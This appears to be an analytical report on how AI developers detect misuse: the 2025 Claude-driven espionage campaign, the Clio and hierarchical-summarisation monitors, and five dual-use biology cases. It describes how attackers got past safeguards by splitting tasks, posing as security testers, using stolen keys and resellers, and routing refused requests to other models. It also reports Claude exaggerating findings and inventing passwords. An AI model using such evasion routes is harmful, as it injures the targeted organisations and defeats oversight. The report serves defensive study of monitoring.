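The large share of questions about poisons makes the case harder to interpret. Many poisons could kill one or a few people without posing the catastrophic risk that OpenAI's High rating is meant to address. Some are chemicals and others are biological toxins, so it is unclear how well the published biology scores apply to them. Someone asking about a poison may also need only one answer, and OpenAI's plan, like Greenblatt's, is weakest in that situation.

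The executives' concern about refusals had some basis. In OpenAI's later tests, GPT-5.2 refused about 15% of harmless biology prompts, and GPT-5.4 refused twice as many. But that does not excuse giving detailed instructions for making a poison, and Astra's scores suggest that OpenAI could reduce unsafe answers without again refusing so many harmless prompts.

The Decoder also repeats the Journal's report that OpenAI lowered GPT-5's risk rating in autumn 2025, after employees kept finding problematic answers. The company rated GPT-5.6 and Astra as High in 2026, so the reported change does not reflect its current position. The incidents began in 2025 and most of the safeguards described above date from 2026, so the incidents are weak evidence about how Astra would respond to the same questions.

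Pearl thought reliable books were probably still more dangerous than AI models, but noted that the technology was advancing. In October 2026, OpenAI tightened ChatGPT's limits on weapons information (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*) and said it would publish a Community Safety Report in 2027.

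## Finding misuse that no single message reveals: the 2025 espionage campaign

In September 2025, hackers used Claude to try to break into about 30 companies and government agencies. Anthropic believes they worked for the Chinese state. They gave Claude small technical tasks that looked like ordinary security work, so a classifier reading any one exchange would have had little reason to block it. Anthropic eventually noticed because the activity went on for so long. To catch a campaign like this earlier, a developer has to look at many conversations together.

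### Why each step can look harmless

Companies often pay security testers to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. A tester and a criminal can therefore send a model the same request. The difference is whether the system's owner has agreed to the attack, which the model usually can't check.

Greenblatt's plan relies on monitors that flag harmful queries far more often than harmless ones. If an attacker's queries look exactly like a tester's, the monitors flag both people at the same rate, and further queries only produce more false alarms.

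Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues give a simpler example in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (2025). A user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The evidence is in what the user does over hundreds of exchanges, and adding up the user's classifier scores won't reveal it if each score is low.

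Suppose 100,000 accounts are used for security testing, and 100 belong to attackers. Suppose also that half the attackers, but only one in 500 legitimate testers, work against many unrelated organisations at once. A search for this pattern would find 50 attackers and about 200 testers. Of the accounts it found, one in five would belong to an attacker, compared with one in 1,000 before the search. That would justify investigating these accounts but not banning them automatically. The search would also miss the other 50 attackers.

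Attackers can also divide their work among several accounts, each with an unremarkable history. To find these attackers, the developer has to look for similarities between accounts, such as many users sending the same unusual instructions.

### Clio: grouping conversations by subject

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, December 2024) describes Anthropic's early method for finding such misuse. The method, also called Clio, uses language models to read conversations and shows staff a summary of what groups of people are doing.

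A model first notes a few facts about each conversation, such as its topic and language, and leaves out private details. Software converts each topic description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then groups conversations whose numbers are similar. A model reads examples from each group and writes a title and summary. Clio arranges the groups under broader headings, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to a group of conversations in which people are producing spam.

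To protect privacy, Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or accounts. Another model then removes any group whose summary still contains private information. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49. At that rate, a service with ten million conversations a day could process all of them for about $4,900 a day.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial multilingual conversations whose topics they already knew. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. They separately checked 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups.

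The 94% figure shows that Clio can sort conversations by topic, but it is weak evidence of how much misuse Clio finds. The artificial conversations did not come from people trying to hide what they were doing, and Clio could correctly label a skilled attacker's work as security testing and still miss the misuse.

The privacy result also applies only to Clio's ordinary use. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, the company skips the minimum group size and the final privacy check. Authorised staff can also trace a group back to individual accounts, which they must do before they can ban anyone. Even the full set of protections has no mathematical guarantee, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how someone might extract private information from Clio's summaries.

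### What Clio found

In one large group of conversations, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and removed the accounts. Clio also found accounts using the same complicated prompt for sexual role-play, and others reselling access to Claude.

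Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic ran Clio on conversations about politics and voting. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was routine campaigning that its rules prohibited, such as writing campaign material.

Clio also helped check the classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model rate how worrying each conversation was, then compared each group's average rating with how often the classifiers flagged conversations in that group. The two measures mostly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged job applications, security-related programming questions, and Dungeons & Dragons character statistics, and had missed many translations of sexually explicit text. Because the ratings also came from a model, this comparison would not reveal misuse that both the model and the classifiers missed.

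Clio's main weakness is that it needs a pattern across many conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say it is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, so it is better suited to finding spam networks than the lone weapon builder in Greenblatt's proposal. They treat its results as leads, and Anthropic did not ban accounts based on Clio's groups alone.

### Summarising long agent sessions

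In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. The company used Clio to look for problems nobody had predicted, and introduced a second method, hierarchical summarisation, to examine individual users more closely. A single exchange with an agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a model cannot read many such exchanges together.

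As Sumers and colleagues explain, one model summarizes each exchange in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened. A model can then read hundreds of these summaries at once, usually all from the same user, and write a report on the overall pattern. The report rates the possible harm and cites particular exchanges, so a human reviewer can check the evidence without reading everything.

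The instructions list known kinds of harm but also tell the model to flag anything else that looks clearly harmful. In one case it flagged attempts to buy ingredients and parts for explosives, which the list did not cover.

Anthropic's reviewers compared summaries of individual exchanges with the originals. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether the exchange was harmful. If 2% are incomplete, a user with 300 exchanges would have about six summaries that lack something important. These gaps matter little for detecting a click farm, where the same behaviour appears hundreds of times, but they matter more for a project with only one or two revealing steps. The reports on overall patterns were harder to check, so reviewers read the exchanges they cited along with a random selection.

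Hierarchical summarisation extends Clio without replacing it. It can reveal one user's project but could miss one divided among many users, while Clio can group similar conversations from different accounts. Apart from the work of known testers, the most harmful activity Sumers and colleagues had found by February 2025 was a small amount of advertising spam, which was much less serious than the espionage campaign that September.

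### How the 2025 campaign worked

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that built its own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A person chose a target, and the software divided the attack into tasks for several copies of Claude. The hackers claimed to work for legitimate security companies and to be testing defences. Claude carried out tasks it might have refused if it had seen the whole plan.

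The group targeted large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, and government agencies in several countries. Most of the attempts failed, but the group broke into a few organisations and stole data from some of them.

Anthropic detected the activity in mid-September 2025. Logan Graham, who leads its Frontier Red Team, told Congress that December that Anthropic had noticed within two weeks of the first offensive activity it could confirm (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, hearing record, 2026). The company then investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them. Some of the group's accounts could therefore have stayed open for up to about 24 days after the attacks began.

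Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, volume and pattern of its requests. Anthropic's shorter summary says people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each attack, such as whether to move from looking for weaknesses to using them. At its busiest, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second. Anthropic first reported thousands of requests per second and corrected this the next day, but some later accounts repeat the original figure.

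Graham compared Claude's contribution to the work of a ten-person team managed by one person. But Claude also made mistakes that slowed the group down. It exaggerated its findings, invented passwords that did not work, and presented public information as secret. The hackers had to check what it told them.

Anthropic stopped the campaign by closing accounts, but some break-ins had already succeeded. The company also warned affected organisations and contacted the authorities. Afterwards it improved its cyber classifiers and began developing systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier and better ways to investigate operations spread over many accounts. By June 2026 it was blocking some cyber requests in real time on its most capable models.

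### Doubts about the evidence

Security researchers soon complained that they could not check Anthropic's account. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, the British researcher Kevin Beaumont criticised Anthropic's report for leaving out indicators of compromise, the technical traces that let other organisations search for the same attackers. He also said the hackers had used standard techniques that existing tools could detect. Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others it had agreements with.

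That answers part of Beaumont's complaint, since defenders with access could use the information, but it does not help anyone else judge whether Anthropic's description is accurate. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but said outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

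The 80–90% figure attracted the most doubt. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, said the campaign looked more like advanced automation under human direction, and that existing software could provide similar savings. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia and New York University, considered the attacks themselves simple but was worried by how much of the coordination the AI had handled.

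Klein acknowledged to CyberScoop that building the software around Claude was the hardest part and took considerable human effort. He said people also reviewed Claude's results before it moved on. So the estimate covers the attacks once the software was running, not the work of building it.

The percentage also depends on how one measures the work. In two examples from Anthropic's report, Claude worked for one to six hours while a person spent two to 20 minutes reviewing the results. The human share of the time in these examples was about 3–5%, well below Anthropic's overall estimate of 10–20%. The human share could be much higher if the work is weighted by importance, because people chose the targets and decided what to steal.

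Anthropic attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group with "high confidence", while MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hacking techniques and campaigns, describes a "likely China nexus". Klein pointed to similarities with earlier Chinese operations and to targets that matched the interests of China's security ministry. The hackers also worked office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop for a Chinese holiday. Klein said there was other evidence he couldn't disclose. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that state hackers would use a closely monitored American model when they could use their own, and suggested that they might have wanted publicity.

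The delay in detecting the attacks matters more for judging the safeguards than these disputes do. Even if Claude did only half the work, a harmful project ran for up to two weeks before Anthropic's monitoring detected it. In *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* (2025), Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, calls this a fast response given how hard the activity was to detect, but points out how much an AI system can attempt in that time.

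Lee also argues that the early stages took place inside Anthropic's systems, where the targets could not see them. This is true of the planning, but Claude also scanned the targets' networks, and their security teams could have noticed those scans. Anthropic's advantage was that it could see attacks on many organisations at once, whereas each target could see only the attack on itself.

### What 832 banned accounts had in common

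In June 2026, Anthropic published *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a broader study of hackers' use of Claude. It examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers matched each account's activity to the techniques in MITRE's catalogue and recorded 13,873 observations of 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 that combined how threatening the person seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The researchers added these parts instead of multiplying them so that an account with working malware but no known victim would still get a meaningful score. The score indicates how much attention a case deserves and does not predict whether an attack would succeed.

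The share of accounts with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think this reflects more use of AI during live attacks, but say better detection may have contributed. They included only accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the figures may not describe all the hackers Anthropic banned, let alone those it missed.

Simple measures predicted an account's risk score poorly, which is the most useful result for anyone designing a monitor. The number of techniques an account used had a correlation of only 0.27 with its score, explaining about 7% of the variation. The person's apparent technical skill was similarly weakly related to the rest of the score. A typical account used 16 techniques. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign used 30 and received the maximum score of 100, but some low-risk accounts used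 more than 30.

The tasks people gave Claude were more informative. About 67% of the accounts used it to develop malware, while only 54 accounts (6.5%) used it to move between machines inside a network they had already entered. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. The difference is partly because the scoring gives such activities more weight, so it is not independent evidence that these accounts caused more harm.

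Guru and colleagues think the espionage group stood out because its software connected many stages of an attack and let Claude choose what to do next. MITRE's catalogue had no category for that. Anthropic has since extended its classifiers and probes to cover techniques associated with high scores, and is developing ways to detect agents that carry out many steps of an attack on their own. To detect such agents, a monitor has to track the order of events and how they connect, because judged by techniques alone, the espionage group would look much like many medium-risk accounts.

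### The same method in the hands of individuals

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the espionage group's methods had spread to "every class of actors we investigated". The report covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Publicly available software now provides much of what the 2025 group had to build itself. Anthropic says individuals and small groups ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

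| Who used Claude | What they did | What AI agents contributed |
|---|---|---|
| One French-speaking political activist | Attacked European parties, media and think tanks, and took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions | Investigated targets and checked one another's findings |
| Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal extortion group | Broke into many companies; one affiliate took data belonging to about 200 customers of a single software provider | Did nearly all the work in the largest part of that theft |
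| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | Targeted about 50 organisations | Continued collecting information and looking for vulnerabilities while the operators were away |
| A Russian espionage operation | Targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe | Revised the group's malware when security products detected it |

Anthropic chose these as its most notable cases, so they don't indicate how common such attacks are. But they support its claim that an operation's sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is responsible. A developer can no longer assume that a large, complicated operation comes from a government or a large criminal group.

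Several of the attackers used stolen API keys, the codes that let a company's software use its Claude account. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that the requests blended in with the owners' legitimate ones. One ShinyHunters attacker used a victim's key for about three weeks. Anthropic says the thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into Anthropic's systems.

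Stolen keys make it harder to recognise an attacker's project from one account's activity. A summary of that activity would mix the attacker's work with the work of the company that owns the account, and an attacker using ten keys would leave only part of the project under each. Banning the account would also cut off the company. The developer has to separate the attacker's activity from the company's and look for the same attacker in other accounts, which is closer to what Clio does than to a review of individual users.

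Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos, which it credits partly to their stricter safeguards. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Fable had been generally available for less than three months when the period ended, access to Mythos was restricted, and Anthropic could count only the misuse it detected. One criminal group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days and tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

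### How OpenAI and Google find hackers

OpenAI also investigates networks of accounts. In February 2024, it worked with Microsoft's threat researchers to close accounts linked to five state-backed hacking groups. In *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), OpenAI said it had disrupted more than 40 networks since then. One case posed the same problem that Anthropic faced with the espionage group. ChatGPT refused openly malicious requests from a set of Russian-language accounts, so the users asked for pieces of code that were not clearly harmful individually.

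Google already follows many hacking groups through its security business, so it can notice an account because of who appears to be using it, even if the requests look ordinary. For *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025), its Threat Intelligence Group studied how groups it knew were using Gemini, with both analysts and language models examining their prompts. In November 2025, Google described a China-linked user who claimed to be in a hacking competition to get help that Gemini had first refused, much as the users of Claude had claimed to be security testers.

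Starting with known hackers works well against established groups but offers little protection against newcomers. Looking for unusual patterns in conversations can find newcomers but produces more false leads. The companies' reports describe successful investigations, but none of those discussed here gives the share of attackers the company missed, so readers cannot tell from them which approach works better.

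At the same congressional hearing as Graham, Google's Royal Hansen put more emphasis on helping defenders. Lee writes that Hansen described AI tools that find and fix software vulnerabilities before attackers can use them. These tools also protect against attackers whose AI models nobody monitors.

### How much a ban at one company achieves

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency mainly blamed widely available hacking software "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A banned attacker can switch to an open model that no developer monitors, or use a reseller to get back to a hosted model through somebody else's account.

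The effect of a ban therefore depends on how many attackers switch and how much worse their new tools are. Suppose a company bans 100 equally active attackers, 80 of them move to another model, and each can then do 75% as much damage as before. Total harm falls by 40%. If 95 of them switched to a model that was 95% as useful, it would fall by only about 10%. Nobody has published good estimates of either number, but the benefit of a ban should shrink as open models improve.

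Attacks have risen, but there might have been even more without bans. The effort that criminals put into stealing Claude keys suggests that they still find hosted models more useful or convenient than open ones. If so, losing access delays them, and losing it repeatedly can delay them further. An investigation can also help people whom a ban would not protect. Anthropic's warnings allowed the organisations attacked in 2025 to look for intruders and fix the weaknesses, whichever model the hackers used next.

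The NCSC said the attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them no capability that a typical attacker lacked. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, had made a similar point earlier that month. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), he blames vulnerabilities that organisations have "tolerated for far too long" and that AI can now help attackers find on a much larger scale. Fixing those vulnerabilities protects an organisation against attackers using any model, including attackers whom no developer can ban.

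## Five cases of dual-use biology research that Anthropic disclosed in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. It banned the accounts but did not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Investigators can read a whole biology research project and still not know whether it is dangerous, whereas they could tell that the 2025 espionage campaign was an attack once they had pieced it together.

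Anthropic said that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence like this before. It withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries, partly because identifying them could put them at risk, but said the users had evaded its rules on where Claude is available. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, lists China, Russia, Iran and North Korea among the countries where Claude is unavailable.

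| Research | Model | What the biology classifiers did | Help from Claude, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya virus | Not named | Blocked every exchange about the grant application | None with the application; some editing of later research |
| Bird flu | Claude Sonnet 4, then Haiku 4.5 | Kept the work off stronger models | Limited and mainly clerical |
| Orthopoxviruses | Claude Opus 5 | Allowed it | A complete draft of a grant application |
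| Venom peptides | Not named | Mostly allowed it | Building a collection of toxins and a system for improving them; no estimate of uplift |
| Toxin redesign | Not named | Mostly allowed it | Design work and progress reports; no estimate of uplift |

Anthropic's classifiers stopped the requests outright only in the chikungunya case. In the others, Claude helped until Anthropic closed the accounts, although headlines generally said that Anthropic had blocked this research.

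### Chikungunya: a blocked request that exposed a platform

In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, sometimes for months. Gain-of-function research genetically alters an organism to give it a new or stronger property. This project concerned the virus's ability to spread and evade the immune system.

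Although the classifier had blocked all the exchanges, Anthropic investigated further because the applicants appeared to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military research institute. The investigation led to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it. Many were virologists, with links to both civilian and military institutions. The platform disguised their locations and used a service with zero data retention, which hid the content of their requests from later review.

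Anthropic says the blocked request would normally have gone through this platform, so the company may have found the platform only because that request took a different route. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own programming, through resellers and fake accounts that the zero data retention terms did not cover. In that work, they described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals. To keep those customers happy, they built a feature that sent refused requests to another company's model.

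Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised its location, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities.

### Bird flu: weeks of help from weaker models

Also in May, Anthropic found a researcher outside the United States who had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks about highly pathogenic bird flu. The virus has killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections, but it does not yet spread efficiently from person to person. The researcher was studying how it adapts to mammals and how it causes severe disease beyond the airways. The results could help health agencies recognise a dangerous natural strain early, but they could also help someone create a dangerous strain. The experiments also carry a risk of a laboratory accident.

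Anthropic's stronger models have classifiers that block work on making pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic. The researcher therefore used Claude Sonnet 4, and later Haiku 4.5, which belong to the company's weakest class of models. Anthropic estimates that Claude gave limited help, mainly clerical work on analyzing data and planning studies, and that a more capable model would have helped much more. The project was at a very early stage, although labels in the data suggested the group probably had samples of the virus.

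Calling Claude's help "clerical" may understate it, since Anthropic says the researcher also used Claude to interpret experiments and decide which to prioritise. The low estimate relies partly on the general finding that these two models can't do expert-level biology, and nobody outside the company can check the estimate against the messages.

Confining someone to a weak model reduces the help they get only while the models without classifiers stay weak. OpenAI already gives its smaller GPT-5.6 models the same High rating in biology as its largest. A developer that relies on this restriction has to extend its classifiers to small models as they improve, including those it sells mainly for their low price.

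### Orthopoxviruses: a grant application in about an hour

Orthopoxviruses include the viruses that cause smallpox and mpox. Anthropic found an account that had been used to draft a grant application for research on them at a state-associated laboratory with high-containment facilities. The account had connections in common with a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned. It belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers, who had exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days.

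One of those customers had used Claude Opus 5 to write the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, experimental design, doses, statistics and fallback plans. The project aimed to identify genes that help the viruses disable immune defences, and to confirm that removing one of them made a virus less harmful in mice. The classifiers allowed the work because its stated aim was a weaker virus, but the same findings would also show which genes to keep if someone wanted a virus to remain harmful.

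Opus 5 also took over when a classifier blocked a virology question to Claude Fable 5, as Anthropic explained in August. Anthropic says Opus 5 can't help a malicious user as much as Fable can, which may well be true. But a scientist whose question to Fable was blocked would still reach a model that could draft a complete virology proposal, subject only to that model's narrower classifiers.

### Venoms and toxins: research the classifiers were meant to allow

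The venom researcher used Claude to build a collection of peptides (short chains of amino acids) from several kinds of venomous animal, then developed a system to generate improved versions. The stated goal was new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines. However, some of the peptides act on targets involved in paralysis, and related toxins are subject to export controls agreed by the Australia Group, whose members coordinate controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The work was part of a state-supported research programme.

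In the other toxin case, a researcher used Claude to redesign several toxins by computer for a national research programme, again mostly with medical aims. The work also covered a protein from a haemorrhagic-fever virus on the World Health Organization's list of priority epidemic threats. When Claude helped write the quarterly progress reports, the researcher told it to keep the descriptions of the toxin and viral proteins vague. That instruction is the most suspicious detail in either case, although scientists have ordinary reasons to be vague about unpublished work.

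Neither project involved anything that could spread from person to person. Many toxins also have established medical uses. Several countries tried to weaponize botulinum toxin, which doctors now inject in tiny amounts to treat migraines.

Anthropic banned both accounts in May and says it did so because the users had broken its location rules. Its classifiers had allowed most of the work because they target information that would help novices make known weapons capable of catastrophic damage, and these users were trained scientists designing new molecules.

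### Why a stricter classifier would not solve the problem

Anthropic could block all such research, as it did when it launched Fable 5, but that would also prevent the medical benefits. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) points out that the harm in a question can depend on who asks it, and in those cases a more precise classifier would not help either.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 requests about redesigning toxins, ten of them from a weapons programme, and nothing in the text distinguishes those ten from the rest. A classifier that blocked 90% of the requests would, on average, stop nine of the dangerous ones and 891 of the legitimate ones. More training examples would not improve this ratio, because the text does not contain the information needed to separate the two groups.

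Investigators can also look at the whole project, the account and the institution. In these five cases, that evidence raised suspicion but did not establish what the research was for.

Even the scientists doing the research may not know its purpose. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers to develop biological weapons. Most of them thought they were doing basic or defensive research. A scientist in a programme like that could answer a developer's questions honestly and still be helping to build a weapon.

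### About 35 research efforts in 30 days

Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, described all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which makes the result sound much worse than it was.

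Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many of the 35 had dual-use potential. If seven did, a ban on everyone at these institutions would stop four ordinary projects for each dual-use one, and some or all of the seven might also be harmless. An institution's name is therefore a reasonable place to start looking but weak evidence against any particular scientist.

The search could also have missed many projects. Anthropic could count a project only if it saw the activity and connected it to an institution, and the chikungunya platform was designed to prevent both, so 35 is best read as a minimum for that month.

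### What happened after the bans

The operator of the chikungunya platform regained access to Claude within days, and within weeks it was developing the platform through consumer subscriptions under new identities. The scientists who used the platform continued to access Claude through partner services with zero data retention.

The operator also began sending biology requests straight to models with looser safeguards, instead of waiting for Claude to refuse them. Claude wrote much of the code for this change, which the operator presented as a way to reduce excessive refusals. A biology classifier would have been unlikely to flag the coding task because it was ordinary programming.

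The chikungunya research continued too, and Claude helped edit some of its results. The new documents described the changes to the virus as losses of function. Anthropic inferred from their existence that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. The classifiers did not stop the research, but they still limited what Claude contributed, because editing is much less useful to a virologist than help with designing experiments.

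Greenblatt's calculations assume that a banned user stays banned, but a ban only briefly interrupted this operator. If a platform runs for 60 days before each ban and needs three days to return, it is offline about 5% of the time. The scientists may lose even less time, because the banned accounts belong to the platform, not to them.

Referring the scientists to the police, the other deterrent in Greenblatt's plan, would not work here either, because a government is unlikely to prosecute scientists for research it funds. Anthropic's other options, such as sharing information with partners and taking down the networks behind the accounts, make things harder for the operator, but it can still try again.

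Sending requests to other companies' models weakens refusals as well as bans. A refusal by Claude prevents harm only to the extent that the next model also refuses or is less capable. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say which model received the chikungunya requests or whether it answered them, so outsiders can't tell whether the refusals made any difference. Anthropic also lost information, because its classifiers had less to flag once the platform stopped sending biology requests to Claude. Anyone looking only at the number of flags could mistake this for a fall in misuse.

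But the operator kept coming back, as the criminals who stole Claude keys did, so it probably still found Claude more useful than the alternatives, at least for programming.

### Vetted users and stored conversations

Anthropic concludes that only programmes for trusted users can safely offer the most advanced biology capabilities. Classifiers would still restrict the most dangerous content. For other content, the company wants evidence about the account and the institution behind it, and enough stored data to detect misuse. Its own verification programme and OpenAI's trusted access already work roughly this way.

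Researchers outside the company have reached similar conclusions. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* recommends identity checks on users of powerful dual-use biological models (specialised tools rather than general chatbots) and physical controls, such as mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Screening would work whichever AI model someone used, but it would do less to stop a laboratory that already has the virus it wants to study, as the bird flu group probably did.

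Vetting would have made the reseller's business harder, because a random email address would no longer have been enough to get advanced help with virology. But as Biopreparat shows, an accurate check of a scientist's identity, employer and stated purpose can still miss what the employer intends to do with the results.

### The dispute over data retention

Customers had already objected to the second part of Anthropic's conclusion. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that Anthropic introduced its 30-day retention rule for Fable to find misuse spread over many sessions and accounts. Many businesses, especially in regulated industries, found the rule hard to accept. Some handle legal documents or drug-safety reports that only authorised people may see.

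On 2 September 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reported that Anthropic was backing away from the requirement after this pushback and that OpenAI had already adopted zero data retention. Eight days later, Anthropic published the five biology cases and argued in them that some retention was necessary.

The compromise is Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a system Anthropic designed with more than 100 customers and planned to introduce in phases from autumn 2026. Customers can keep their conversations in their own cloud storage, encrypted with their own keys. Automated systems search recent activity for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop biological capabilities, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the conversations. Any warnings go directly to the customer.

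This should work well when a criminal has hijacked a bank's account, because the bank wants to know and can act on the warning. It would not work if the customer were responsible for the misuse. Under the same arrangement, the operator of the chikungunya platform would have received warnings about its own users.

Anthropic can reduce this risk by choosing which customers are eligible. Anthropic's *Covered Models* states that, until the new system is ready, eligible organisations can use Fable with zero data retention for their own internal applications. The real-time classifiers still apply to them, and Anthropic can withdraw the arrangement. But some companies that build products on Claude may also offer zero data retention to their own business customers, on terms agreed with Anthropic. The scientists on the chikungunya platform kept their access through partners with zero data retention,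 so those terms need to require careful checks on who the customers are.

The retention rule covers only Fable and Mythos, but all five biology cases involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, which eligible customers can still use with zero data retention. The rule would therefore not have revealed any of the five. If Anthropic thinks retention is necessary for advanced dual-use biology, the orthopoxvirus case is a strong argument for extending the rule at least to Opus 5, or for restricting what Opus 5 will do in virology.

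### Scientists in excluded countries

The scientists could have had harmful or legitimate reasons for evading Anthropic's location rules. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that a wish for secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but that the scientists might simply want the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, who asked Gounder for anonymity, said the cases were "compatible with legitimate researchers circumventing geoblocks" to get the same help as colleagues in the United States and Europe.

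Anyone in an excluded country has to evade the location block to use Claude. If vaccine researchers and weapons researchers all do so, an investigator can't use the evasion to tell them apart. The deliberately vague progress reports are better evidence, because the location block doesn't explain the vagueness.

Excluding these scientists can block legitimate research. Koblentz noted that all the research Anthropic described concerned pathogens that currently threaten public health in different parts of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Vetting does not help a virologist in a country that Anthropic refuses to serve.

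Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defence now at the Council on Strategic Risks, thinks the exclusion is justified. He argues in Volz's New York Times report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, so their researchers should not have access to such capable models. According to Anthropic, American intelligence agencies also think several states probably have active programmes. Weber's argument does not require any individual researcher to be guilty, because a state can use the work of scientists who know nothing of its plans. The argument is much stronger for the most capable models than for the clerical help that Haiku can give.

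Rules based on nationality can also exclude far more people than this argument justifies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the June export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied to every foreign person inside the United States, which would include foreign scientists in American laboratories.

Anthropic can enforce location rules without proving what a scientist intended, but a ban on these grounds doesn't show whether the research was harmful. Anthropic gave no indication that it would have banned the venom researcher for doing the same work in a permitted country, and its classifiers would have allowed the work there too. A malicious scientist in a permitted country would therefore have faced few obstacles.

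### What outsiders can check

Koblentz said it was impossible to determine what relationship, if any, the research had to a state weapons programme. To judge that, he would look at the scientists' publications, their institution and its affiliations, their funding, and other evidence that the country has such a programme. Anthropic withheld most of this information to protect people who may be innocent. That is a good reason, but it means readers have to rely on the company's own description of each case.

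The experts who read the report before publication drew stronger conclusions than Anthropic did. Weber called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who briefly directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, said the cases supported concerns about bad actors covertly using AI to develop pathogens. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Volz that the company did not know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but found it concerning that a military institution was doing gain-of-function work.

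Koblentz's reading fits the published evidence better than Weber's. He pointed out that the US military also sponsors research on infectious diseases that could threaten its troops. Common Dreams reported that Anthropic had found no concrete instance of a scientist trying to use its technology for nefarious purposes. The five cases don't establish Weber's view of what some of these governments are doing, though he may be right.

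Anthropic also has an interest in its conclusion. It sells access to its models, already runs a verification programme for life scientists, and had just faced complaints about data retention. Evidence that biology needs vetted users and stored conversations supports these policies. In June, before the cases appeared, an anonymous biologist complained in *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone* that outsiders could not inspect the company's tests of biological risk. The biologist worried that strong claims with little public evidence would lead to heavy regulation and slow medicine, while Chinese models would soon offer the same capabilities anyway.

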